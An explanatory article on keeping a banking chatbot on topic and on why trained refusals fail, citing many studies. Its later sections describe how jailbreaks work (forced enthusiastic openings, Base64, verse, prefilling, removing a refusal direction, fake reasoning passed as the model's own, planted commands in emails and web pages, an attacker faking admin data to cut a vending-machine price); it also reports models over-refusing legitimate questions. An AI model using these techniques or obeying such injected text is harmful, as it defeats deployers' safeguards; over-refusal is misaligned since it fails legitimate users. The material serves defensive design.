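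The letters GB/T mark a standard as recommended rather than mandatory. The website Tech Jacks Solutions points out that such a standard becomes an obligation in practice once regulators refer to it in enforcement. CSET is less sure that the stricter measures can be enforced, given the fierce competition among Chinese AI companies. The rules apply to a large industry. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had completed the registration required before public launch, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

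Chinese models refuse questions about Chinese politics more often than others do. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 such questions, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, and the other five refused between 0% and 2.8%. Pan and Xu caution that their study is observational and doesn't prove that regulation caused the difference. They also counted refusals of every kind, so the figures don't show how many came from keyword lists.

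Other research suggests that lists cause only a small part of the withholding, at least at DeepSeek. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, asked the company's R1 model about 646 topics on which Chinese authorities had suppressed articles. For 12 topics, they received an error message or an empty reply, as a keyword filter might produce. For another 72, the model discussed the topic in its visible reasoning, but its final answer contained none of the topic's key terms. A blocklist can't write a different answer, so these cases probably reflect the model's training. Some may not be censorship, because an answer that paraphrased the topic would also contain none of the terms.

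*R1dacted* (2025) gives further evidence that training matters. Of 10,030 prompts that DeepSeek-R1 censors, DeepSeek-V3 censored only about 13%. A fixed input blocklist would have stopped the same prompts whichever model was behind it.

### Where a list is reliable

A keyword list works best when the thing to block is a specific string. Suppose the bank is planning a merger under the code name "Quillfeather" and wants the assistant never to mention that name. Nobody uses the word for anything else, so the filter will have almost no false positives, and it will catch the name whenever the model spells it normally.

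Card numbers are nearly as easy. Their last digit is calculated from the others, so a program can check the arithmetic and rule out nine in ten random sixteen-digit strings. Account numbers can be harder, because a pattern for eight-digit ones also matches a date written as 07102026. The bank can compare each match with its list of account numbers, or mask the digits and let the rest of the message through, which does less harm when the match is wrong.

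Even for exact strings, a list protects mainly against accidents. If the assistant can read the merger documents, a determined user may get it to write the code name backwards or describe the merger without naming it. The bank should keep those documents away from the assistant and use the list only to catch accidental mentions.

No single word or phrase identifies requests for investment advice. The first few entries in a bank's blocklist catch the obvious requests, but after that the bank has to add words that customers need for ordinary business. A customer who has named two funds and asks which is better may use the same words as a customer comparing two savings accounts. If so, any list that blocks the first message will also block the second, however long the list is.

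## Keeping a chatbot to its subject

If the blocklist proves too crude, the bank can keep its assistant off investment advice in several other ways. The easiest is to add a few paragraphs to the system prompt, and the strictest is to have employees write every answer in advance.

### Instructions in the system prompt

The bank can describe in the system prompt what the assistant is for, what it must decline and how it should word a refusal. Models usually follow such instructions. The extra text adds slightly to the cost of each message and causes almost no delay.

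In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested how well models keep to a job described this way. They wrote system prompts for 21 assistants, including BankHelper, which may explain card activation and balance checks but may not give financial advice. They asked each assistant 50 on-topic questions, checked by three people, and plainly off-topic ones from a pool of 3,351 exam questions on subjects such as astronomy and law. They also asked disguised versions of the exam questions, which a language model had rewritten to look like part of the assistant's job. The table gives the English-language results for eight of the models, as percentages.

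| Model | On-topic questions answered | Plainly off-topic questions refused | Disguised questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8 | 95.1 | 95.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8 | 99.9 | 99.2 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1 | 98.4 | 63.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7 | 98.9 | 37.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8 | 97.6 | 92.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9 | 7.9 | 78.0 |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1 | 99.3 | 28.7 |
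| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6 | 69.7 | 4.2 |

The three largest commercial models nearly always recognised a plainly off-topic question. The smaller ones were erratic; GPT-4o mini refused a third of the legitimate questions, and Claude 3.5 Haiku answered almost anything that wasn't disguised. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may score differently.

The wording of the system prompt made a large difference. Lei and colleagues divided each prompt into eight sections and added them one at a time. With only the opening description, Llama-3.3 refused 18% of the plainly off-topic questions. Lists of its tasks, permitted behaviour and forbidden behaviour raised this to 33%. Rules for resisting manipulation brought it to 73%, and a set refusal message to 85%. The last two sections, sample answers and a summary, lowered it to 71%. The order was always the same, so it's unclear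 how much each section would have helped on its own. The full prompt also reduced the share of on-topic questions that Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model answered, from 91% to 72%.

The bank can also have its software add a reminder after each customer message. Lei and colleagues tried one that tells the model to return to the system prompt and state whether it will answer the question before responding to it. Llama-3.3 then refused 85% of the disguised questions, up from 4%, and still answered 98% of the on-topic ones. With the same reminder, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused 94% of the disguised questions but answered only 57% of the on-topic ones. A bank would have to test the reminder on the model it uses, and again when the developer replaces that model.

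Lei and colleagues also conclude that models which reason step by step before answering are easier to lead off topic. Their results for Alibaba's Qwen-3 family are less clear. Of the seven sizes they tested with and without reasoning, five refused fewer plainly off-topic questions when reasoning, but the 4-billion and 30-billion-parameter versions refused many more. This may be because they compared separate reasoning and non-reasoning models at those two sizes, but ran a single model in two modes at each of the other five.

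When an instruction fails, the customer gets a fluent answer on another subject. No filter triggers, so the bank learns of the failure only if somebody reads the conversation or complains.

### Similarity to example sentences

A separate filter can compare each message with examples. It uses an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and lower the further apart they point. For vectors a and b it is

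(a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The bank could collect a few dozen real customer questions, average their vectors and block any message whose similarity to that average falls below a threshold. It could also compare the message with the nearest individual examples. Either check takes little compute and usually finishes in a fraction of a second. Unlike a keyword list, both methods can place "Is now a good time to buy gold?" near other questions about investing even if they share no words.

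It is worse at telling what a customer wants to do with a subject. "What is a bond?" and "Should I buy this bond?" are both about bonds, so their vectors are likely to be close together, but the bank allows only the first.

In *Evaluating Lightweight Embedding Guardrails for Cost-Effective Misalignment Mitigation*, Rzepka, Muraji and Obayashi (2026) tested what happens when a user pads an unrelated question with on-topic words. Their chatbot answers questions in Japanese about export controls, the rules on which goods and technology may go abroad. They had only 86 genuine questions to build the filter from. For the test, they put one to five randomly chosen export-control terms in front of each of 336 questions the chatbot should refuse.

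One method measured similarity to the average example, and the other used a simple classifier trained to separate the 86 genuine questions from 86 others. The comparison used the same embedding models for both, and the choice of model mattered as much as the method.

| Method | Embedding model | Refused with one added term | Refused with five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the average | bge-multilingual-gemma2 | 99% | 100% |
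| Similarity to the average | multilingual-e5-large-instruct | 55% | 9% |
| Trained classifier | bge-multilingual-gemma2 | 98% | 51% |
| Trained classifier | multilingual-e5-large-instruct | 98% | 68% |

Rzepka and colleagues suggest that genuine questions form a tight cluster in the better embedding model, so stray terms push a message further away from it. With the classifier, the same terms pull the message across the boundary. But they report only how many unwanted questions each filter refused, and a filter that refused everything would also score 100%. If unusual terms push a message away from the cluster, they may do the same to a genuine question that contains several. The better embedding model also took about ten times as long to run as a small one.

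### A small trained classifier

A classifier needs examples of both allowed and forbidden messages, and a new chatbot has no customers to supply them. Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, solved this by using GPT-4o to generate more than two million pairs of a system prompt and a user message, half of them on-topic and half off-topic. They trained two small classifiers on a subset of these pairs to estimate the probability that a message is off-topic for its system prompt. The same classifier can serve a bank and a travel agency because each supplies its own system prompt.

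One version converts the system prompt and the message into separate vectors and compares them, while the other processes the two texts together. Chua and colleagues compared both versions with methods that need less computation and methods that need more, using 17,201 invented pairs of system prompts and messages.

| Method | Off-topic messages caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity between message and system prompt | 42% | 97% |
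| Nearest of six examples | 63% | 94% |
| Instruction in the system prompt, GPT-4o | 97% | 94% |
| Trained classifier, texts processed separately | 95% | 99% |
| Trained classifier, texts processed together | 99% | 99% |
| GPT-4o mini as judge | 99% | 95% |

Each trained classifier took about 0.03 seconds per message on a modest graphics processor. Half of the invented messages were forbidden, so the 99% precision would drop to about 50% if only 1% of the bank's messages were forbidden.

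GPT-4o had also written the classifiers' training examples, which probably helped them. When Llama 3.1 wrote the test pairs instead, the version that processes the texts together caught 94% and the other caught 90%. But on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests that Chua and colleagues paired with random system prompts, the first version caught 83% and the second 99%. A lead of a few points on model-written test messages is therefore a poor reason to choose one classifier over another.

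Chua and Khoo work at Singapore's Government Technology Agency, which has used the off-topic filter internally since September 2024. Its teams typically set the threshold for blocking a message at an off-topic probability between 0.4 and 0.6. They can retrain the classifier on real messages as they arrive, without changing the main model. A wrong decision is harder to explain than a blocklist match, because the classifier produces only a score and doesn't identify an offending word.

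Training the main model to recognise off-topic questions is riskier than training a separate classifier, which can be switched off if it is badly trained. Lei and colleagues trained two models this way with 2,000 examples. The smaller one, Qwen-3 with 4 billion parameters, refused 60% of plainly off-topic questions before the training and 3% afterward.

### A second language model as judge

The bank can also use a second language model as a judge, as in OpenAI's cats-and-dogs example, and give it a written description of the assistant's job. OpenAI's *Off Topic Prompts* documents a ready-made check of this kind. The deployer chooses a model, describes the permitted subjects and sets the confidence at which the check triggers, which is 0.7 in that document's example.

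A judge can apply distinctions that are hard to express as examples, such as "explain how bonds differ from shares, but don't say which the customer should buy". The bank can change that sentence without collecting new data or training anything, but it pays for an extra model call on every message and has to wait for the result.

OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* gives times for a different check that also uses a language model. The median was 1.2 seconds with GPT-4.1 nano and 4.0 seconds with GPT-5, and the slowest 5% of GPT-5's checks took at least 6.7 seconds. Running the judge alongside the main model hides part of this delay. Choosing the smallest judge may sacrifice too much accuracy. When OpenAI limited false positives to 1%, GPT-4.1 mini caught 98.6% of the cases it should have flagged, while GPT-4.1 nano caught none, because even its most confident warnings included too many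 harmless cases.

A topic filter can also fail when the model identifies a topic correctly but words it differently from the deployer's list. In Drupal, a widely used system for building websites, the *Restrict to Topic Guardrail* has a model name the topics in a message, then compares them with the deployer's lists. By default, the wording must match exactly. If the bank forbids "investment strategies" and the model reports "investing", the software finds no match. It lets the message through if the bank has only a list of forbidden topics, but blocks it if the bank also has a list of permitted topics, because the message matches none of those.

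Drupal's alternative mode instructs the model to copy topics from the list and accepts similar spellings. Its documentation gives the example of a model returning "banana fruit" when the list contains "banana". Drupal compares the two texts with a standard PHP function that divides twice the number of matching characters by the texts' combined length. The example scores 12/18, or 0.67, which is below Drupal's default threshold of 0.75. If the software uses this score unchanged, it won't accept the documentation's example unless the deployer lowers the threshold.

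### Scripts and fixed answers

Before large language models, many chatbots followed scripts, and deployers can still script part of a chatbot's job. Bank employees, for example, write several ways a customer might report a lost card and the steps that should follow: ask which card, freeze it, offer a replacement. The software compares each new message with the sample phrasings and starts the script that fits best. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails toolkit combines a language for writing such rules with a search for the most similar examples, according to Rzepka and colleagues.

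Matching against examples takes little time, so most of the work is writing and updating the scripts. Scripts suit procedures in which the bank knows every step. Their failures are easy to see, because customers get stuck. A customer who is halfway through replacing a card and asks whether a pending payment will still go out may be asked the same question again or told that the assistant didn't understand.

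A script keeps a chatbot on topic only if it also controls the words sent to the customer. In the strictest arrangement, the software sends only answers that employees have approved. A bank might write 300 of them, including one that refers investment questions to a human adviser. A language model can still choose among them, but the software accepts only a number from 1 to 300 and ignores any other output.

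No wording can then get a fund recommendation out of the assistant, because none of the 300 answers contains one. A customer who manipulates the model can only make it choose the wrong approved answer. No filter on free text can guarantee such a limit on what the assistant says. The answer may still not fit the question, though. A customer who was tricked into sending money might receive the answer about transfers that failed for technical reasons. Customers who ask a question the employees didn't foresee get a referral, and whenever fees change, someone has to edit the answers that mention them.

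Many deployers want more flexibility, so they let the model write its answer from documents. *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (2026) describes such an assistant for scientists who submit structures to the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of the shapes of proteins and other biological molecules. A small model call first screens out off-topic messages, which also avoids searching the documentation for them. For the rest, the software retrieves relevant passages, and the main model writes an answer based on them. The system prompt instructs the model to say when the passages are insufficient and to direct the user to the support team.

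This helps the model stay on its subject, but the model still composes the text and can add something that isn't in the documents. If the bank wants the guarantee that fixed answers give, its software has to show the retrieved passage word for word.

### What a second filter adds

Suppose the bank runs two filters on every message and blocks it if either one flags it. Each filter misses 5% of forbidden messages and wrongly flags 2% of allowed ones. If their errors were independent, both would miss 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of forbidden messages, and at least one would wrongly flag 1 − 0.98² = 3.96% of allowed ones.

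With 1,000 forbidden and 99,000 allowed messages a day, the result depends heavily on how many errors the filters share.

| Overlap between the filters' errors | Forbidden messages missed | Allowed messages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Only what chance would produce | 2.5 | 3,920 |
| Half of each filter's errors are also the other's | 25 | 2,970 |
| All errors are the same | 50 | 1,980 |

The second filter changes nothing in the last case. In the middle case, it halves the misses but turns away another 990 customers. The bank could instead block a message only when both filters flag it. If the filters' errors were independent, this would cut wrongly blocked messages to about 40 a day but let through 98 forbidden ones.

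Real filters usually share many errors, because the same messages are hard for all of them. "Which would you pick?" gives a classifier and a judge equally little information. Filters also share errors when their makers used the same training examples or the same vague definition of investment advice. OpenAI warns that a language model used as a check has the same vulnerabilities as the model it protects, so one manipulative message may get past both. Lei and colleagues' results also suggest common weaknesses. In their main test of twelve open models from six families, the disguises produced by a single rewriting model lowered the English refusal rates of eleven.

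The bank can measure the overlap by running both filters on the same labelled messages and counting the ones both miss. To reduce the overlap, the bank should base the second filter on different information. OpenAI recommends combining language-model checks with fixed rules or older kinds of classifier. A check on the finished answer also helps, because it examines different text.

Filters can also run in sequence to save time, with a fast one handling the clear cases and passing the rest to a slower one. If a small classifier takes 0.03 seconds and sends one message in ten to a judge that takes 1.5 seconds, the average delay is 0.18 seconds. However, the judge can't correct the classifier's confident mistakes, because it never receives those messages.

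### Conversations that drift

A customer may reach a forbidden subject gradually, through questions that each follow naturally from the last answer. She asks what her savings account pays, then whether that is less than inflation, then what people do to keep up with inflation. The assistant mentions funds among other things, and she asks, "Which would be best over ten years?"

A judge that receives only the latest message will probably miss a change of subject. Giving it the whole conversation takes more compute with every turn, and OpenAI warns that instructions have less effect as the surrounding text grows. A reasonable compromise is to give the judge the last few messages and also check the chatbot's answer.

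Once the model answers one off-topic question, it is more likely to answer another. Lei and colleagues showed this with a human resources assistant. They began each conversation with a disguised question that the model was likely to answer, then asked a new one.

| Model | Plainly off-topic questions refused, before and after | Disguised questions refused, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% → 53.0% | 68.9% → 2.8% |
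| Qwen-3 (30B) | 99.9% → 80.6% | 94.9% → 69.5% |
| Mistral (24B) | 99.9% → 99.3% | 92.9% → 29.2% |

The likely reason is that the earlier answer stays in the model's input, where it serves as an example of how the assistant responds. If an output filter blocks an off-topic answer, the bank's software should therefore delete both the question and the answer from the history it sends with the next message. Otherwise the blocked answer remains in the model's input even though the customer never saw it.

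Ordinary on-topic conversation weakened refusals less. When Lei and colleagues put legitimate banking questions before plainly off-topic ones, Gemma-3 and Mistral answered about 3% to 6% of the off-topic questions they had otherwise refused, and Qwen-3 answered none. The effect was larger for disguised off-topic questions, especially with Gemma-3.

### Questions with an allowed and a forbidden part

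Another customer writes, "My card's been stolen, and should I move my savings into gold?" A filter that can only block or allow the whole message must either delay urgent help or risk prompting investment advice. Drupal's check, for instance, blocks a message if it matches any forbidden topic, even if it also matches a permitted one.

The main model can treat the parts separately if the system prompt tells it how. Lei and colleagues' prompt for a travel assistant says to ignore an unrelated request and answer only the part about travel. It would be better for the bank's prompt to say to answer the allowed part, then state briefly that the assistant can't advise on gold. A customer who gets no reply to the second question may think the assistant overlooked it and ask again.

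The input filter then has to let mixed messages through, which makes the output filter more important. It can pass an answer that explains how to freeze the card and declines to discuss gold, and block one that recommends gold. It needs test examples of both, because a filter that blocks any mention of gold would also block the correct answer.

Some questions are harder to split because they concern a single decision, such as "Should I close my savings account to buy shares?" The bank's assistant can explain the notice period and any interest the customer would lose, then refer her to an adviser for the rest. OffTopicEval didn't test such questions, so the bank would have to write its own and agree beforehand on what a good answer contains.

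### What to expect from ordinary customers

Lei and colleagues' figures for plainly off-topic questions give a rough idea of how well a good system prompt can work without a separate filter. At the rates they measured for Claude Opus 4.1, a bank's chatbot that received 1,000 off-topic and 99,000 legitimate messages a day would answer 49 of the off-topic messages and turn away about 190 of the legitimate ones. At Gemini 2.5 Pro's rates, it would answer only one off-topic message but turn away about 5,200 legitimate ones.

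The bank should expect more misses than this on investment advice, because a question about funds uses the same vocabulary as one about savings accounts, while an exam question about astronomy is far from banking. It may turn away fewer legitimate customers than the test suite suggests, since they will mostly ask simple questions about cards and fees. A small classifier or a judge that the bank has tested on its own borderline cases should catch many of the remaining requests, particularly if it also checks the answers. Ordinary customers rarely keep trying, so the assistant can be dependable in daily use even though a persistent person could still get it to recommend a fund.

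Restricting what the assistant can send improves reliability more than adding another filter does. The bank could start by sending only approved text about fraud, complaints and investments, where a bad answer would do the most harm, and let the model write freely about opening hours and card designs. An investment question that the software fails to recognise would still reach the model, which might then make a few recommendations. If the bank can't accept even one such recommendation, it has to use approved answers for everything.

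## Why trained refusals fail under rewording

A bank that lets its assistant write freely also relies on the refusals that the developer trained into the model. Someone who wants help with a weapon may get past the bank's topic filter by presenting the request as a question about cards, which leaves the model's own refusal as the next obstacle. Current models refuse nearly all such requests when users state them plainly, but rewording a request can still get an answer.

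### How developers teach a model to refuse

Before safety training, a language model can be prompted to explain almost anything in its training text, including how to buy illegal firearms. Developers change this by training it further on a much smaller set of examples. According to *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, a Spokesman-Review article first published in The New York Times, they typically show the model thousands of requests it shouldn't answer, and it learns to recognise others from these.

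The simplest method uses demonstrations. The developer pairs each dangerous request with a well-worded refusal and trains the model to reproduce it.

Preference training uses two answers to the same request, and a person or another model picks the better one. For a dangerous request, that is usually the refusal. A common version, direct preference optimisation, adjusts the model to increase this quantity:

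log [p(better) / p₀(better)] − log [p(worse) / p₀(worse)]

Here p is the probability the model now assigns to an answer, and p₀ is the probability it assigned before this training. The quantity grows when the refusal becomes more likely or the harmful answer less likely.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers to malicious requests. A scoring program rates the answers, and training makes highly rated behaviour more frequent.

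Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and developers can train this reasoning too. In 2024, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI described deliberative alignment, a method that teaches a model the text of the company's safety policy and trains it to reason about how the policy applies to a request. This should help with unfamiliar wordings, because a request breaks the same rule however the user phrases it, but it also gives attackers the reasoning as a new target.

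### Competing goals and gaps in the training

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives two explanations for why refusals fail. Its experiments used GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, which are now obsolete, but later research still builds on both explanations.

The first reason is that a model's training goals can conflict. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse dangerous requests. An attacker can write a prompt in which refusing would go against the other two goals, for instance by telling the model to start its answer with an enthusiastic phrase. The instruction looks harmless, so the model follows it. Refusals rarely follow such an opening in the text the model originally learned from, so it continues with the harmful answer. When Wei and colleagues replaced the phrase with a plain greeting and kept the rest of the prompt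 the same, GPT-4 no longer gave the harmful answers, which suggests that the phrase caused the failure.

The second explanation is that safety training does not cover everything the model can do. GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 could follow instructions in Base64, a code that represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols. They had probably learned Base64 from their original training text, but their safety training probably contained no dangerous requests in it, so they could understand such requests without having learned to refuse them.

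Wei and colleagues tried their attacks on 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety tests and on 317 others that GPT-4 generated. The attacks succeeded on more than 96% of the requests, including all 32 from the companies. The researchers counted any on-topic answer as a success without checking its accuracy, so the figure measures how often refusal failed rather than how much useful help an attacker got.

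They also argued that larger models wouldn't solve the problem. A larger model still has competing goals, and it may learn more languages, codes and styles that its safety training has to cover.

Developers have since closed many of the gaps known in 2023. Six OpenAI models released in 2025 gave harmful answers to at most 4% of plain dangerous requests and standard jailbreaks (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, 2026). But gaps remain for less familiar wordings. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports that techniques a model can resist one at a time may still get past its refusals when combined. Writing requests in verse also weakens refusals. Researchers in Italy used it to get past the safeguards of 31 AI systems, according to The New York Times.

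Sometimes a model answers a reworded request because the request is legitimate. In June 2026, the programmer Simon Willison quoted the security specialist Katie Moussouris on a reported jailbreak of Claude Fable 5. According to Willison (2026), the model refused when testers asked it to review code for security problems but complied when they asked it to fix the code. The testers then turned its output into scripts for testing the repairs. Moussouris argued that defenders need this kind of help, and that Anthropic couldn't remove the ability without making the model worse at fixing software. Somebody has to decide which of the two requests the model should refuse before more training examples can resolve a case like this.

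### The first words of the answer

Because a model writes its answer token by token, the log-probability of the whole answer is a sum:

log p(answer) = log p(first token) + log p(second token, given the first) + …

The preference-training formula depends only on the sum of the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens. So training can make a harmful answer unlikely by lowering the probability of its first few tokens and leaving the rest almost unchanged.

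Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared versions of the Llama-2 and Gemma models with and without safety training. They found that the training mainly changed the opening tokens of a response. A model that begins with "I can't help" will usually go on to refuse, but if it begins cooperatively, the training does much less to stop it from completing the answer.

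Suppose that before safety training, a model opens its answer to a dangerous request cooperatively 90% of the time, and completes the harmful answer in 90% of those cases. If safety training lowers only the rate of cooperative openings, to 0.1%, the model will complete a harmful answer 0.09% of the time. An attacker who can dictate the opening will still get a complete harmful answer 90% of the time. These figures are invented, but they show how a model can pass a test of ordinary requests and still be easy to manipulate.

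Wei and colleagues' experiment exploits this weakness by instructing the model to open its answer enthusiastically. Some developers have also let customers who connect their own software to a model write the beginning of its answer themselves. This is called prefilling. Willison quotes Anthropic's 2025 safety report on Claude Opus 4 as saying that prefilling sometimes drew out harmful behaviour. People using Anthropic's own chat site couldn't prefill answers, but a deployer's software could. A bank that uses prefilling to set the format of its answers should therefore keep customers' text out of the prefilled part.

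Later research suggests that developers can make refusals less dependent on the opening of the response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared ordinary preference training with a version that introduces the examples in stages. It measured how strongly each method suppressed the tokens of 200 unsafe answers. In all three models tested, total suppression was about three times as large with staged training. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, where the effect of ordinary training has usually faded, average suppression was 9.0 with staged training, compared with 3.3 with ordinary training. The models trained in stages also resisted prefilling better.

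A model's internal activity can contain evidence that an answer is harmful even while the model continues to write it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the markers that normally open the assistant's turn into the middle of harmful answers, then examined the model's internal activity at those markers. This activity distinguished harmful from harmless text more clearly as the answer grew longer. The signal was much weaker at the answer's ordinary words.

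### A single direction for refusal

Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers for every token, often several thousand long. A direction is a fixed pattern in these numbers that can be present more or less strongly. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues (2024) compared these numbers in open models given harmful and harmless requests, and found one direction that largely controlled whether the models refused.

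If x is the list of numbers for a token and r is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1, the following calculation removes that direction:

x′ = x − (x · r) r

When Arditi and colleagues removed a direction linked to refusal from models' internal activity, the models answered most harmful requests. Adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The models could still write competent answers without the direction, so refusal appears to be partly separate from understanding a request. A rewording might therefore work by activating the direction only weakly while keeping the request understandable. But the experiment changed the models' internal activity rather than the wording of requests, so it doesn't prove that successful rewordings work this way.

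The finding has had practical consequences for models that anyone can download. A tool called Heretic automates the removal of refusals, and the head of the AI security company Alice told The New York Times that people can now do this from a phone. A customer of the bank can't use Heretic on the bank's model because he can only send it messages, not alter it.

### How a model judges who is speaking

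Reasoning models also depend on telling their own reasoning apart from a user's text, and attackers can blur that distinction. Markers in a model's input label the system prompt, the user's messages, the model's reasoning, its answers and outside material. The model should act on its own reasoning but be wary of a user's claim that a dangerous request is allowed.

Ye and colleagues tested whether a model would treat fake reasoning as its own. They had another language model imitate the target model's reasoning style and write a passage concluding that the request was permitted. They attached this passage to the user's message. They sent the target one message for each of 313 harmful requests and did not try again if it refused.

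The attack succeeded on more than 80% of requests to o4-mini and OpenAI's two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, and on 17% to 52% of requests to the three versions of GPT-5. The newer safety training probably helped, but far less than it did against plain requests and older jailbreaks.

The quality of the argument made little difference. Fake reasoning succeeded 63% of the time with a plausible justification and 60% of the time with an absurd one, such as the colour of the user's shirt. Style mattered much more. When Ye and colleagues had a language model rewrite the passages to keep the argument but remove the target's characteristic phrasing, average attack success fell from 61% to 10%.

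Rewriting a passage can change more than its apparent source, so Ye and colleagues also examined the models' internal activity. They took ordinary web text, put each passage under each of the five labels, and trained a simple classifier, which they call a role probe, to identify the label from that activity. Since the text was identical under every label, the probe could learn only the effect of the labels.

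They then used the probe on a conversation with gpt-oss-20b about gardening. The table gives the average probability that the probe assigned to "this is the model's own reasoning" for passages that were the model's reasoning.

| Labels on the conversation | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Correct | 85% |
| None | 83% |
| Everything labelled as the user's message | 85% |

With the correct labels, the user's messages scored 3% and the model's answers 5%, so the probe could separate the three kinds of text. But the reasoning's score stayed the same when it was wrongly labelled as the user's. The model's internal activity followed the style of the text instead of the label.

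The probe's scores also predicted which attacks would work. Ye and colleagues grouped 626 attempts by how strongly the fake reasoning registered as the model's own. Attacks succeeded 9% of the time in the lowest group and 90% in the highest. They found a similar pattern in 1,000 attempts to plant a command in a web page that the model was summarising. The command succeeded 2% of the time when it barely registered as the user's words and 70% when it registered most strongly. Just stating that the next lines came from the user could raise the score.

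The same method may explain why long system prompts lose their force. The later text appeared, the less it registered as part of the system prompt, even with the correct label added. If the bank's model behaves the same way, a ban on investment advice at the end of a long system prompt will carry less weight than one at the beginning.

Ye and colleagues used the probes on only four open models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and ran the fake-reasoning attack only on OpenAI models released in 2025. *A fundamental flaw leaves LLMs strikingly vulnerable to attack* (2026), an article by Will Douglas Heaven in MIT Technology Review, reports that Cui and Ye have since had similar results with models from Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek, but the published study doesn't include those tests. Role confusion explains only attacks in which text imitates a more trusted source. A gap in safety training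 better explains attacks that put a dangerous request in verse, since they don't imitate another source.

### Training against an automated attacker

Developers can have a program search for unfamiliar attacks and then train the next model to resist them. OpenAI has worked on this for several years. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a program that generated jailbreaks and prompt injections. The company later trained another program to attack its web-browsing assistant.

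Its largest published effort is GPT-Red, an attacking model that OpenAI uses only internally. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe training it against several defending models at once. In a typical round, a defender has an ordinary task, such as answering a question from a set of emails. GPT-Red may alter one email to try to make the defender leak private data. It tests a version and revises the text based on the defender's response before submitting a final attack.

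GPT-Red earns a reward when the defender leaks the data, unless the attack breaks the rules of the exercise, for example by changing something a real attacker couldn't reach. The defender earns a reward for both resisting the attack and completing its original task, which discourages it from refusing everything. Training then updates both models, and the next round begins.

In an early experiment, an attacker that could revise its text in this way succeeded on more test cases than one that made the same number of separate attempts. An attacker trained against a single defender often repeated one kind of attack, so Wallace and colleagues used several defenders with different weaknesses.

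GPT-Red learned to write fake reasoning much like that in Ye and colleagues' experiments, apparently without exposure to their work. It also attacked an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office. It added false data that made its message appear to come from an administrator, which got the system to cut an expensive item's price to 50 cents.

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that the program GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that the program doesn't consider.

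OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In one test, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of fake-reasoning attacks, and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. A version called GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, in which a user's message tries to override the deployer's instructions. OpenAI also reports that the model did not lose general ability or refuse legitimate requests more often, but its announcement gives no over-refusal figures. All of these results come from the company's own tests.

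A customer trying to get around the bank's ban on investment advice would use this kind of attack, direct prompt injection, so the improvement should help the bank. But these tests used rules that a program could check exactly, such as never revealing a PIN. Deciding whether an answer amounts to investment advice takes judgement, and a model could be very good at protecting a PIN but less reliable at making that decision.

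The figures are even less informative about dangerous subjects. GPT-Red also practised jailbreaks, trying to steer a conversation towards forbidden help, and was rewarded more the closer the answer came to the most harmful one possible. But Wallace and colleagues say it had less training on these jailbreaks, and on attacks spread over several messages, than on prompt injection. They give no comparable before-and-after figure for requests about weapons or drugs.

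### Past attacks and the general rule

Cui objects that this approach amounts to giving the model a list of things it shouldn't do, and that no list is complete. She told MIT Technology Review that it reminded her of Bart Simpson writing the same promise on the blackboard a hundred times and misbehaving anyway.

Ye and colleagues distinguish two ways a model can resist a planted command. It can detect that the command comes from an outside document, however the command is worded, or it can detect that the command resembles an attack from its training. The second way requires the developer to anticipate each new kind of wording, which they call "perpetual whack-a-mole". They believe that current models mostly resist in this way, because people who adapt their attacks keep breaking models that score almost perfectly on standard tests.

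Resistance based on familiar patterns also harms legitimate users. A bank customer might paste in a message ordering her to move her savings at once and ask whether it is a scam. A model trained to resist any text of this kind may refuse to discuss it. A model that could reliably recognise the message as quoted material could safely explain the warning signs without following its instructions.

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI accept part of the objection. They write that a fixed collection of attacks is too small, and that models quickly overfit to its patterns, learning those examples without learning to resist others. They try to solve this with an attacker that improves along with the defenders.

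The researchers' best evidence that the training works comes from attacks they kept out of it. They split one set of GPT-Red's attacks by success rate, trained GPT-5.6 on the less successful half and tested it on the more successful half. They also held back whole groups of tasks, including everything involving coding assistants. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each of these tests, and 89% in the best case. After correcting one grading error, the researchers found that it also resisted every attack in a collection written by people for a public competition.

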